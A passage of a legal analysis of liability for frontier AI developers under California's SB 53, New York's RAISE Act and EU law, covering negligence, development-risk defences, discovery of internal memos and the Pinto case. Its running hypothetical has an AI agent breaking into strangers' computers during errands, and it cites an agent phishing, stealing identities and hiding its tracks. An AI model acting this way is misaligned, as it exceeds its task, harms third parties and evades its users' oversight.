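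Signatories to the code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within fifteen. These categories include less severe harms than the American ones, and the ruined computer might count as serious harm to property. Signatories keep their documentation for at least ten years. They publish summaries of the framework and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the regulator sees much more than the public.

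### What the laws leave to the courts

An injured person cannot recover damages under SB 53. Only the attorney general can sue for its civil penalty, and the only private suits it provides for are by employees, over violations of its whistleblower rules. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill had traded away liability provisions. New York's text states that it does not create a private right of action. The EU's AI Act also gives injured people no claim for compensation, though its recitals preserve their rights under product liability law.

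SB 53 and the RAISE Act both provide that their duties add to existing ones and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A plaintiff can therefore still bring an ordinary negligence suit and offer a violation of either statute as evidence. It is less clear whether the violation could establish negligence per se. In New York, a developer might argue that allowing this would bring back the private lawsuit that the legislature excluded. The plaintiff could answer that negligence is an existing remedy, which the Act preserves. In both states, the *Gorris* limit is a further obstacle in smaller cases, because a duty aimed at preventing billion-dollar disasters may not be meant to protect against damage to a single computer.

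California plaintiffs may have another route. The state's Unfair Competition Law lets people who have lost money or property sue over unlawful business practices, often even when the statute the business broke does not itself let private parties sue. They can obtain restitution and court orders but not damages. It is unclear whether courts will accept SB 53 violations as a basis for such suits.

Neither American statute addresses how much compliance helps a defendant in a private suit. Both use the phrase "deemed in compliance", but only about compliance with the statute itself, for instance when a developer puts the required information in a system card. The default rule therefore applies, and compliance is only evidence of care. That evidence would probably carry little weight, because a developer can comply by publishing an accurate account of a dangerous model. California's legislature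 also wrote in SB 53 that safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care", which makes it hard to argue that disclosure replaces care.

European providers may rely on the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, but under its own terms, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Following the code also does not create a defence to a claim for damages. A breach of the Act, however, could count against a provider under the Product Liability Directive if courts treat the Act's duties as product safety requirements.

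The confidentiality provisions limit public access to some of a developer's documents but don't stop a plaintiff from requesting them in a lawsuit. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from in-house use and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, under which anyone can ask a state agency for documents. New York exempts the first two from its own public records law. Neither statute mentions discovery, and California's Public Records Act provides that it does not affect litigants' discovery rights. A plaintiff can ask the developer for its own copy of an incident report and for the test data and messages behind it. A judge may order the plaintiff's lawyers to keep trade secrets confidential, but they can still use the documents in the case. When California's legislature wants to prevent discovery, it does so explicitly, as it has for the records of hospital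 peer-review committees.

Plaintiffs may find it harder to get the state's copy, since California lets public bodies withhold some information received in confidence. New York's office can send reports to other government bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing them between states through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's exemption covers only its own public-records law, so another state would need its own grounds for refusing a public-records request.

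The EU's AI Act requires regulators to keep the information they receive confidential, but a court can still order the developer to produce its own documents. Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant can ask for such an order after presenting enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

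### Enforcing the developer's own promises

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly enforce the developer's own framework, rather than setting a test that a model must pass or a limit on risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53, California's law, as a way to gather evidence for later policy while relying on companies for technical expertise. It lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices that California still has to make.

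OpenAI's experience shows why the detail matters. In May 2026 it published a framework that promised to rate each new model's risk from tier one to tier three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI then released several models without assigning any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI is "confident" that it complied and points to the assessments it published under an older framework, which did not cover loss of control. Whoever is right, the allegation rests on OpenAI's specific promise to assign tiers. If OpenAI had promised only to "assess risks in each category using appropriate methods", the Midas Project would have had much less to check.

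In the break-in example, suppose Developer A's framework had promised not to release any agent that broke into more than 2 machines per 1,000 test errands. A would have broken that promise by releasing its agent, which broke into 3. It would also have broken the law if the promise was part of the framework that SB 53 requires. If the framework had promised only "proportionate safeguards", A could have released the same agent and argued that it complied. The public learns more from the more exact promise, and the company's engineers get a clear limit, but the attorney general and plaintiffs also get something definite to enforce.

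A vague framework is also risky, because New York requires detail and a jury may take an empty framework as a sign that the company did not think seriously about the danger. A developer can loosen its framework to avoid breaking it, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If the change permitted a release that later hurt someone, the plaintiff would quote the justification. State fines add little to these incentives. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California and $600 million in the EU.

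Without a statute like SB 53, American courts generally do not treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard of care. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told the jury that the store's employee manual was evidence of what Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the standard is objective and a company may set rules that go beyond it. The court also reasoned that this approach encourages good practices without turning them into legal duties. Many courts still let juries see such rules as evidence.

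SB 53 complicates that approach by making compliance with the framework a statutory duty. After a disaster on the scale the law is meant for, a plaintiff could argue that a broken promise was negligence per se. The developer could reasonably reply that the doctrine assumes the legislature has decided what care requires, while SB 53 leaves most of that decision to the company. A court that accepted this reply would probably still let the jury consider the broken promise. The suit that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI in November 2026 also alleges that the company failed to follow internal policies.

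California may set more of the standards itself. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for mandatory baseline standards, independent testing and wider incident reporting. If these became law, developers could violate a standard they had not written, but compliance would also be better evidence of care, because someone other than the company would have judged what was safe enough.

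### Voluntary standards

Some lawyers argue that voluntary standards already influence what counts as negligence. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published in 2023. Juries may consider industry custom, and a published standard can show that a precaution was well known and feasible. SB 53 strengthens the argument by requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. If a developer commits in its own framework to following NIST's recommendations, the attorney general can penalise it for not doing so.

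The NIST framework is most useful against a company like Developer C, which never tested for break-ins, because it recommends testing before release and regularly afterwards. It is much less useful for deciding whether Developer A was careless, because it explicitly leaves the acceptable level of risk to each organisation. A jury could not use it to decide whether 3 break-ins per 1,000 errands was too many. The framework also recommends documenting the risks that remain after safeguards, and by following that advice Developer A would create a document showing that it knew about the remaining break-ins.

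Following common practice doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid liability either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. Voluntary standards therefore influence negligence cases mainly by identifying steps a careful company would be expected to take.

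### Federal testing before release

In 2026, the US government began examining some frontier models before release under a formally voluntary arrangement. A June executive order called for a framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system has emerged in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

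Taking part is unlikely to preempt a tort suit. An executive order can displace state law only if it rests on power that the Constitution or Congress gave the president. A company with federal permission to release a model can also still wait or add safeguards.

A developer could still tell the jury that it had submitted its model for federal testing. How much this helped would depend on what the officials examined and concluded, which may be hard to prove. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, and federal agencies can restrict their employees' testimony in private lawsuits. The testing could also hurt the developer. If federal testers found the break-ins and told the developer, their message would be in its files, and a plaintiff could use it to show that the developer knew about them.

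## The defence that nobody could have known of the danger

A developer with no such warning in its files may argue that nobody could have known of the danger when it released the model. American lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defence, but they also use the phrase for the arguments that a company followed industry practice or that nobody could yet have built a safer product. In the break-in example, Developer C might say that no other company tested agents for break-ins, that no available filter would have stopped them, or that no one knew agents did such things. These arguments need different evidence, and only the last is about knowledge of the danger.

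### Industry custom

The usual authority on custom is the Second Circuit's tugboat case, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). The two tugs had radios, but the sets belonged to the crew and did not work. Other tows that got the forecast took shelter. A reliable set cost little, yet only one towing line supplied them to its tugs. Judge Learned Hand wrote that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". He did not need to go that far, because only some tugs had radios and the industry therefore had no settled custom. Later courts have adopted his broader statement anyway.

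Industry custom helps plaintiffs more than defendants. According to Lawfare, courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence, but following them as only some evidence of care. Developer C could tell the jury that no competitor tested for break-ins, and the jury could still decide that the whole industry was careless. If even one competitor had described running such a test in a system card, C's argument would be weaker still, because the plaintiff could show that the test was practicable.

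### The safest feasible design

A company can know about a danger and still argue that nobody could have designed the product to avoid it. In *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980), a man was thrown into the water when his fishing boat hit a tree stump. The propeller killed him, either as he first fell out or after the boat circled back towards him with its motor still running. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor when the driver leaves the controls. The Supreme Court of Texas upheld a verdict for the dealer, which had presented evidence that such switches were not yet on the market when it sold the boat in 1973. The court said this evidence concerned what the technology and economics of the time allowed, not industry custom. A dissenting judge thought the majority had confused the two. He considered the kill switch a cheap device, based on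 an old idea, that the industry simply had not used.

Developer A could make this argument if 3 break-ins per 1,000 errands was the lowest rate any filter could achieve. It would defeat a claim that A should have used a better filter, but not a claim that A should have warned people or kept the agent off the market. A's records would probably settle whether a better filter was possible, since they would show which filters its engineers tried and how well each worked.

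### Unknowable risks in American law

In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), asbestos manufacturers argued that they could not have foreseen the danger to insulation workers before about 1968. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, who had worked with asbestos insulation since the 1930s and had developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. An expert witness had testified that dozens of articles on asbestos and its effects on people appeared before 1935. The court held each manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert, which includes keeping up with research. A manufacturer must also test its product as thoroughly as the danger warrants, without waiting for others to discover the harm. None of the defendants had ever tested the effect of their insulation on the workers who installed it.

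By that standard, a frontier developer is expected to know what is in academic papers, public incident reports and its rivals' system cards, even if its engineers haven't read them. Under *Borel*, a manufacturer could still argue that even an expert who tested properly would have missed the danger.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court closed that gap for asbestos by treating the manufacturers as if they had known of the danger and not letting them prove that science could not have revealed it. The court reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that a trial about what scientists could have discovered decades earlier would be expensive and confusing. It added that what is known about a danger depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so making companies pay for undiscovered hazards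 would encourage them to spend more. This last argument applies strongly to frontier AI, because developers do much of the research on how their models misbehave.

Two years later, in *Feldman v Lederle*, the New Jersey Supreme Court limited its *Beshada* ruling to the circumstances of that case. The plaintiff's teeth had turned grey after she took the antibiotic Declomycin as a small child, between 1960 and 1963. Its manufacturer, Lederle, argued that it had not known of this side effect. The court held that a manufacturer is liable for failing to warn of a danger only if it knew or should have known of it. But the manufacturer must prove that the information was not reasonably available or obtainable when it distributed the drug. If it learns of a danger later, it must warn doctors as soon as reasonably feasible. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Feldman v. Lederle Labs*, doctors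 began to complain to Lederle in mid-1963, and it added a warning by the end of that year. Records of such complaints can establish the latest date on which a company could still claim not to have known of a danger.

The New Jersey Supreme Court restated the *Beshada* rule in an asbestos case in 2020. Most states, however, hold a manufacturer liable only if it knew or could have known of the risk. The California Supreme Court adopted this requirement for warning claims, including those brought in strict liability, in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). The plaintiff must show that the risk was known, or was knowable from the best scientific knowledge that experts generally recognised at the time.

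The California court explained how strict liability still differs from negligence when this defence is allowed. Suppose a manufacturer gives no warning because its own tests contradict what other scientists have found. If a jury thought that reasonable, as it might, the manufacturer would win a negligence case. It would still lose under strict liability, because the scientific community knew of the danger. A developer therefore could not rebut a well-established finding about agents like its own just by producing a reassuring internal test.

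*Anderson* concerned missing warnings. Justice Broussard, who agreed with the result, noted that the defence might not be available if a plaintiff claimed only that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, which is one of California's two tests for a design defect. He cited the case of a woman who developed toxic shock syndrome after using a tampon in the ordinary way. Because she relied only on consumer expectations, the trial judge could refuse to tell the jury that the manufacturer had no duty to warn of unknowable dangers. If a court treated an AI agent as a product, the stranger whose computer it wrecked could similarly argue that nobody expects an agent given a harmless task to break into someone's computer.

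### The European development-risk defence

EU product liability does not depend on fault, so a manufacturer's ignorance is normally irrelevant. The main exception is the development-risk defence. Under the 1985 directive, the manufacturer had to prove that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when it put the product into circulation.

This test is objective. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), the European Commission objected to a British statute that based the defence on what a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered. The Commission thought this turned the defence into a question of reasonable care. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed the complaint in 1997 because the Commission had not shown that British courts would misapply the directive. But the Court also explained that the directive requires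 courts to look at the most advanced knowledge in existence, not the industry's usual practice, and to presume that the manufacturer had that knowledge, whatever its own engineers had read.

The Court added the qualification that the knowledge must have been accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court in the case, illustrated this by comparing research from an American university in an international English-language journal with research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria. He thought it unrealistic to expect a European manufacturer to know of the Manchurian research. But he also thought a single accessible opinion could defeat the defence, even if most scientists disagreed with it.

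A manufacturer may know that some of its products are dangerous without being able to tell which ones. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people sued in England after blood transfusions infected them with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that donated blood sometimes carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test that could identify an infected bag. The High Court held that the defence did not apply, because a manufacturer that keeps supplying a product after the danger is known does so at its own risk. The judgment does not bind courts in the EU, and an Amsterdam court had accepted the defence two years earlier in a case about blood infected with HIV. On the English court's reasoning, a developer that knew its agent sometimes broke into computers could not rely on the defence just because it could not predict which task would lead to a break-in.

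Article 11 of the new directive keeps the defence but changes the wording. It refers to the "objective" state of knowledge, which writes the Court's interpretation into the text. It also covers knowledge both at release and during "the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer controls software for as long as it can supply updates, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control until it withdraws the model.

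The article refers to the time of release "or" the period of control, so a manufacturer might argue that ignorance on the day of release is enough. The directive's recitals mention only the period of control, which suggests that it is not. If courts follow the recitals, a developer that released an agent in January and learned in March that it broke into computers would not have this defence for a break-in in April. Monitoring logs and incident reports would then matter as much as pre-release tests.

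Member states can refuse to allow the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg refused it for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products made from the human body. The new directive lets states keep such exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state can also create a new exclusion for a specific category of product, which could include AI systems, if it can justify this in the public interest. It must notify the Commission of the proposal and then wait six months. Some parliaments had not passed their implementing laws by early December, so the list of exclusions for new products was not final.

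### A finding that only one company has seen

Suppose Developer A never publishes its test report, and a rival releases a similar agent without testing it for break-ins. Both agents later damage strangers' computers.

The report defeats this defence for A. In an American warning claim, the plaintiff can use the report to prove that A actually knew of the danger. In Europe, A would have to prove that nobody could have discovered a defect that its own engineers had discovered. A court is unlikely to accept the argument that a secret result falls outside the objective state of knowledge because no one else had access to it, since A itself had discovered the result and written it down.

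The rival is in a better position, because a secret finding does not by itself end the defence for a company that could not see it. In the blood case, the judge gave unpublished research kept inside one company's laboratory as an example of inaccessible knowledge. California's reference to generally recognised knowledge leads to much the same result.

The plaintiff can still argue that the rival could have found the danger itself. Under both *Borel* and the European defence, courts consider what a manufacturer could have discovered, as well as what others had already published. If A found the break-ins by running simulated errands with ordinary, published methods, its rival could have done the same. If the rival's agent also broke into machines in 12 of every 1,000 errands, a test of 250 errands would have revealed at least one break-in about 95 percent of the time. The rival would have a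 much stronger defence if A had found the problem with a secret technique for examining the model's internal workings.

How a court describes the danger may matter even more than access to A's report. A court could define the danger broadly, as agents sometimes breaking into computers to complete a task. OpenAI's agents publicly did this when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so no developer that released an agent afterwards could plausibly call that danger unknowable. A court could also define it narrowly, as one particular model breaking in when an errand involves a locked folder, which only someone who had tested that model could know. The blood case supports the broader description, because the judge asked whether people knew that blood could carry the infection, not whether they knew about a particular bag. American courts also tend to ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

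If developer A describes the break-ins in a system card, a European court will presume that every other developer knows of them. One company's disclosure can therefore remove its competitors' defence. A confidential report to a regulator would probably not have this effect, because competitors could not read it.

### Dangerous behaviour that no precaution would prevent

A developer may know that its model could misbehave without being able to predict how or prevent it. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that negligence law handles this situation badly. When a driver runs over a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer for others. Weil expects courts to be equally narrow about AI, asking whether a developer used well-established safety techniques but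 not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it.

In Weil's example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks, so even a careful user would not notice. To win a negligence case, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one.

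Weil makes the argument more forcefully in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes. It concerns emergent behaviour, which develops in a model without anyone designing it. Weil writes that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" where current science cannot predict or prevent such behaviour, because a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take.

Ramakrishnan replies that a developer can be negligent in deciding to release the model. He relies on *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, in which Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot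 do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts rarely question a decision to go for a drive, but he attributes this to social norms that tolerate the ordinary risks of driving. He sees no such tolerance for releasing an AI model that might do serious harm. He thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it told a jury that it had released a dangerous model because it could not make the model safer.

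Ramakrishnan also looked for cases in which an AI developer had argued that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. The absence of the argument is only weak evidence of what courts would accept. Many of the suits he cites allege that chatbots encouraged suicide, and OpenAI says in one of them that it had tested its model for risks to users' mental health. A company that claims to have tested for a danger can hardly call it unforeseeable. A developer facing a more unusual harm might still try the argument.

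The cases Ramakrishnan cites support him on risks that a developer knows about, but they show the limits of his answer. *Lance* applies to a company that knew or should have known of the danger. In *Bolton*, the injured woman lost because players had hit a ball out of the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the judges decided that a reasonable club could disregard so small a risk.

Fifteen years after the tugboat case, Learned Hand proposed a rule that clarifies the remaining disagreement. Under this rule, a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Here the precaution is not releasing the agent, and its cost is the benefit everyone would lose. Suppose no filter can reduce break-ins below 3 per 1,000 errands, and each errand is worth $2 to the user and the developer together.

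| Damage from each break-in | Expected damage per errand | Is release negligent? | Does the stranger recover under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $1.50 | No | Yes |
| $1,000 | $3.00 | Yes | Yes |

When each break-in costs $1,000, Ramakrishnan is right that the developer can be found negligent even though no better filter exists. When it costs $500, the release is reasonable and the stranger bears the loss, while the user and the developer keep the benefit. Weil's objection still holds in the $500 case, and he favours strict liability because it would make the developer pay in both cases. Ramakrishnan considers the $500 result defensible, at least for models that bring large benefits to people other than the developer. Strict liability would give developers a reason to withhold useful capabilities, because they would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit.

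No one can do this calculation for a danger that nobody could have imagined, and its victims cannot recover damages for negligence. Large frontier developers will rarely be able to claim that a break-in was unimaginable, because SB 53 already requires their safety frameworks to cover catastrophic cyberattacks by models acting on their own.

Ramakrishnan accepts that proving carelessness may be too expensive for victims when a model has clearly malfunctioned. He suggests that courts let a jury infer negligence from the malfunction, as they already do for some accidents that rarely happen without negligence. The developer could still use its test records to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care. Those records would be much less useful under the strict version of this idea in product liability law. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* warns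 that because developers write AI safety measures as instructions to prevent harm, any harm would count as a malfunction and make the developer liable, even if it was unavoidable.

Legislatures could also settle the question. California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, although they may still dispute foreseeability and causation. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make a developer liable when its system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would rule out the defence that a model "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design". The bill would also declare frontier development an abnormally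 dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A developer sued for such harm under the bill could not escape liability by proving that thorough tests had revealed nothing.

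## How internal risk documents are used against companies

Most developers that test a frontier model will find and record something worrying. Suppose an engineer at Developer A sends colleagues a memo in March, a month before release. The engineer reports that the agent broke into 12 machines per 1,000 errands before the company added its filter and 3 afterwards. A stronger filter cut the count to 1 but slowed the agent, so the engineer recommends delaying the release by two weeks to fix the slowdown. A vice president replies that the release date will not change. In June the agent ruins the stranger's computer, and the stranger sues.

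### From a laptop to the jury

The stranger's lawyers can request the memo without knowing that it exists. In a federal lawsuit, each side may ask for any unprivileged document that is relevant to a claim or defence, as long as the request is proportionate to the case. The lawyers would ask for all documents about the agent entering computers without permission. Developer A's lawyers would then search employees' laptops, email and chat accounts for them, withhold any that are privileged and hand over the rest. The stranger's lawyers could also question the engineer and the vice president under oath.

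Finding the memo in a large company's files can be an enormous job. A Ford spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the company had faced tens of thousands of lawsuits and produced millions of documents. A suit over one ruined computer would hardly justify a search on that scale, so the memo would more likely emerge in a suit over a death, or in one that combined many claims. Later plaintiffs would then know the memo existed and could ask for it.

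The judge has to decide whether the memo is relevant before the jury sees it. A document is relevant if it makes any fact that matters to the case more or less probable, which is a low bar. Developer A could still ask the judge to exclude the memo by arguing that the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

A's next objection would be hearsay. Courts generally exclude a statement made outside the courtroom if a party offers it to prove that the statement is true. But the federal rules make an exception when a party offers an employee's statement against the employer, if the employee made it about their work while they held the job. The stranger can therefore use the memo to prove that the agent broke into 12 machines. California's state courts apply a narrower exception, which requires the employee to have had authority to speak for the company on the subject.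 That employee is usually someone senior. Even there, the hearsay rule does not block the memo if the stranger offers it only to show that the company had received a warning.

Developer A cannot use this exception for its own memo, because the exception covers only statements that an opponent offers. To prove that its filter cut the break-ins to 3, A would have to put the engineer on the witness stand or show that the memo was a routine business record. Logs from a test that the company runs before every release qualify as business records more easily than a single memo. A developer that wants its records to protect it therefore has a reason to test on a fixed schedule.

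### What the memo can prove

Once the memo is in evidence, the stranger's lawyers can use almost every line of it. The break-in count proves the danger was foreseeable, because an employee had already observed it. The date proves notice, meaning the company knew before the release and had time to act.

The passage about the stronger filter describes a feasible alternative design. In California, once the plaintiff shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to justify it, so in theory the plaintiff doesn't need to present an alternative. *A Voice of Reason* (Page, 2002) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers told the legal scholar Gary Schwartz they preferred to present one anyway. Jurors find it persuasive that the company could have made a cheap fix.

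The plaintiff can also use the same passage to help prove causation. The agent that A released broke into 3 machines per 1,000 errands, and with the stronger filter it would have broken into 1. So there is about a two-in-three chance that the stronger filter would have prevented this break-in, which meets the "more likely than not" standard.

Finally, the stranger's lawyers would use the vice president's reply to argue that the company consciously disregarded a known danger, which could make it liable for punitive damages. The best-known example of that argument is the Ford Pinto case.

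### The Ford Pinto

In May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind at roughly 30 miles per hour. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe disfigurement. The California Court of Appeal reviewed the evidence in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

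Ford had put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a collision, and close to bolts that could puncture it. The company crash-tested the car partly to see whether it would meet a proposed federal limit on fuel leaks in a 20-mile-per-hour impact. It did not. The plaintiffs' evidence included these internal records:

| Record | Content | What it helped to prove |
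|---|---|---|
| Report and film of crash test 1616 | A prototype hit a barrier at 21.5 miles per hour; bolts punctured the tank and its filler neck came off | The defect; Ford's knowledge of it |
| Engineering cost study, February 1971 | A shielded tank above the axle would cost about $10 per car, and a tank within a tank about $5 | A feasible alternative |
| Report to a product review meeting, April 1971 | Delaying tank protection from 1974 to 1976 would save $20.9 million; the protection cost $4 to $8 per car | Managers' knowledge; their reason for waiting |

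Ford objected to all of this evidence. It pointed out that the filler neck had not come off in Gray's car, but the court replied that the test had also shown the bolts puncturing the tank. Ford argued that the cost study concerned a different car, but a witness testified that the figures applied equally to the Pinto. The April 1971 report dealt with later model years, so following its advice would not have changed Gray's car. The court still allowed the jury to infer from the report that managers knew of a cheap remedy before Gray's car went on sale and delayed it to save money.

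Harley Copp, the former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, connected these records to particular people. He testified that Ford's highest management had approved the car knowing that the tank was vulnerable and that fixes were cheap. Other evidence supported him, showing that engineers had sent the test results up the chain of command and that a vice president had chaired the April 1971 meeting. Two engineers had told Copp that they knew about the problem but had no power to change the design. Ford argued that these two were not managers. The court answered that they had either raised the problem with management or decided to do nothing themselves, and that either way people with managerial authority had made the decision. It added that an employee's level in the company does not necessarily determine whether they have that authority.

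The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge considered more than 40 times the compensation excessive and cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. The Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award against Ford. Under its test, a plaintiff must show that the company knew its conduct would probably have dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them, but not that it wanted to hurt anyone.

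Ford also objected that almost any design carries some possible danger. The court agreed that injury must be probable, not merely possible, but it stressed that Ford had endangered thousands of buyers rather than looking at each car separately. By the same reasoning, Developer A could not defend itself by pointing out that each errand had only a 0.3 percent chance of ending in a break-in.

One of Ford's experts testified that the Pinto met all federal regulations. The leakage limit that the Pinto failed in testing was still a proposal when Ford built Gray's car. Complying with the rules in force did not protect Ford from punitive damages, because its own tests had revealed a danger those rules did not yet cover.

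### Constitutional limits on the award

The US Supreme Court has since limited punitive damages under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it told courts to consider how blameworthy the conduct was and how the award compares with the harm and with the civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it added that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional.

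These limits have reduced punitive awards against Ford. In *Romo v. Ford Motor Co*, a jury awarded $290 million in punitive damages over a rollover that killed three members of a family. The Supreme Court sent the case back for reconsideration under *State Farm*, and the California Court of Appeal cut the award to about $24 million. In *Buell-Wilson v. Ford Motor Company*, another rollover case, a jury awarded $246 million, which the trial judge cut to $75 million, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy. The appeal court then cut it to $55 million, about twice the compensatory damages.

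The Supreme Court sent that case back too, because it had meanwhile decided *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007). When the California court reconsidered *Buell-Wilson*, it explained that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, but may consider those injuries when judging how bad the conduct was. The court left the $55 million in place. A test report that implies thousands of other victims can therefore still increase an award.

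If the stranger's computer and files were worth $2,000, nine times the compensation would be $18,000. Courts sometimes allow a higher multiple when outrageous conduct causes a small financial loss, but thousands of claims would threaten a developer much more than one would. Comparing punitive damages with civil penalties might also help AI developers. The court in the Pinto case treated low fines for unsafe cars as a reason to award more in punitive damages. Since *BMW v. Gore*, a defendant can argue that low fines are a reason to award less, and the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is only $1 million per violation.

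### The memo that the jury did not see

The most famous document about the Pinto is missing from the table above. In Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), the magazine reported that Ford had waited eight years to make cheap improvements because a cost-benefit analysis, which put a price on human life, showed that they would not pay. Mother Jones also printed the calculation, from an internal Ford memo:

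- Benefits: 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burn injuries × $67,000 + 2,100 burned vehicles × $700 = $49.5 million
- Costs: 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137 million

Schwartz corrected this story in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. The calculation concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, as its title indicates, but Grimshaw was injured in a rear-end collision. It covered all 12.5 million American cars and light trucks, while Ford had sold only about two million Pintos. WardsAuto, summarising Schwartz, adds that Ford wrote the memo for federal regulators, that the regulators put a value on human life, and that the memo did not discuss the cost of lawsuits. Ford's analysts wrote the memo in 1973, after Gray's death, so it cannot explain how Ford designed the car.

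The trial judge excluded the memo from evidence. Jurors still heard Copp testify that Ford weighed lives and injuries against its savings, and the Court of Appeal later condemned Ford for doing so. The plaintiffs had used the crash tests and the other cost studies to prove what Ford knew, so Schwartz's correction does not undermine the verdict.

Schwartz also questioned whether the Pinto was unusually dangerous. *Polishing up the Pinto* (Danley, 2005) gives a rate of 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos each year, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally. It also gives a death rate from fires in rear-end collisions of 2.74 for the Pinto, about 22 percent higher than the 2.24 for comparable cars. The Pinto may therefore have been an ordinary small car overall and still have had the specific weakness that the crash tests revealed.

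Nine years after Schwartz's article corrected the story, MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* still described Ford as having rejected an $11 improvement to each Pinto because of a cost-benefit analysis. A company that writes down a calculation like this cannot control how people later describe it.

### Do jurors punish companies for weighing risks?

Schwartz saw a conflict between the legal standard for product design and what jurors will accept. Two weeks before the Pinto case went to the jury, the California Supreme Court had held that a manufacturer could defend a design by proving that its benefits outweighed its risks. A company has to compare the two to prove this, but Schwartz believed many companies avoided the comparison because jurors found it unconscionable.

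Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this belief after two verdicts against carmakers. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over burns to people in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had compared the risk of fires with the cost of design changes. A judge later cut the award to about $1 billion. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy, Sergio Jimenez, was thrown from a minivan and killed when its rear door opened in a crash. A new latch would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. A federal appeals court overturned that verdict in 2001. Viscusi thought jurors in such cases compared the 50 cents with the death of a child they knew by name, rather than the cost for all the vehicles with the number of deaths the change would probably prevent.

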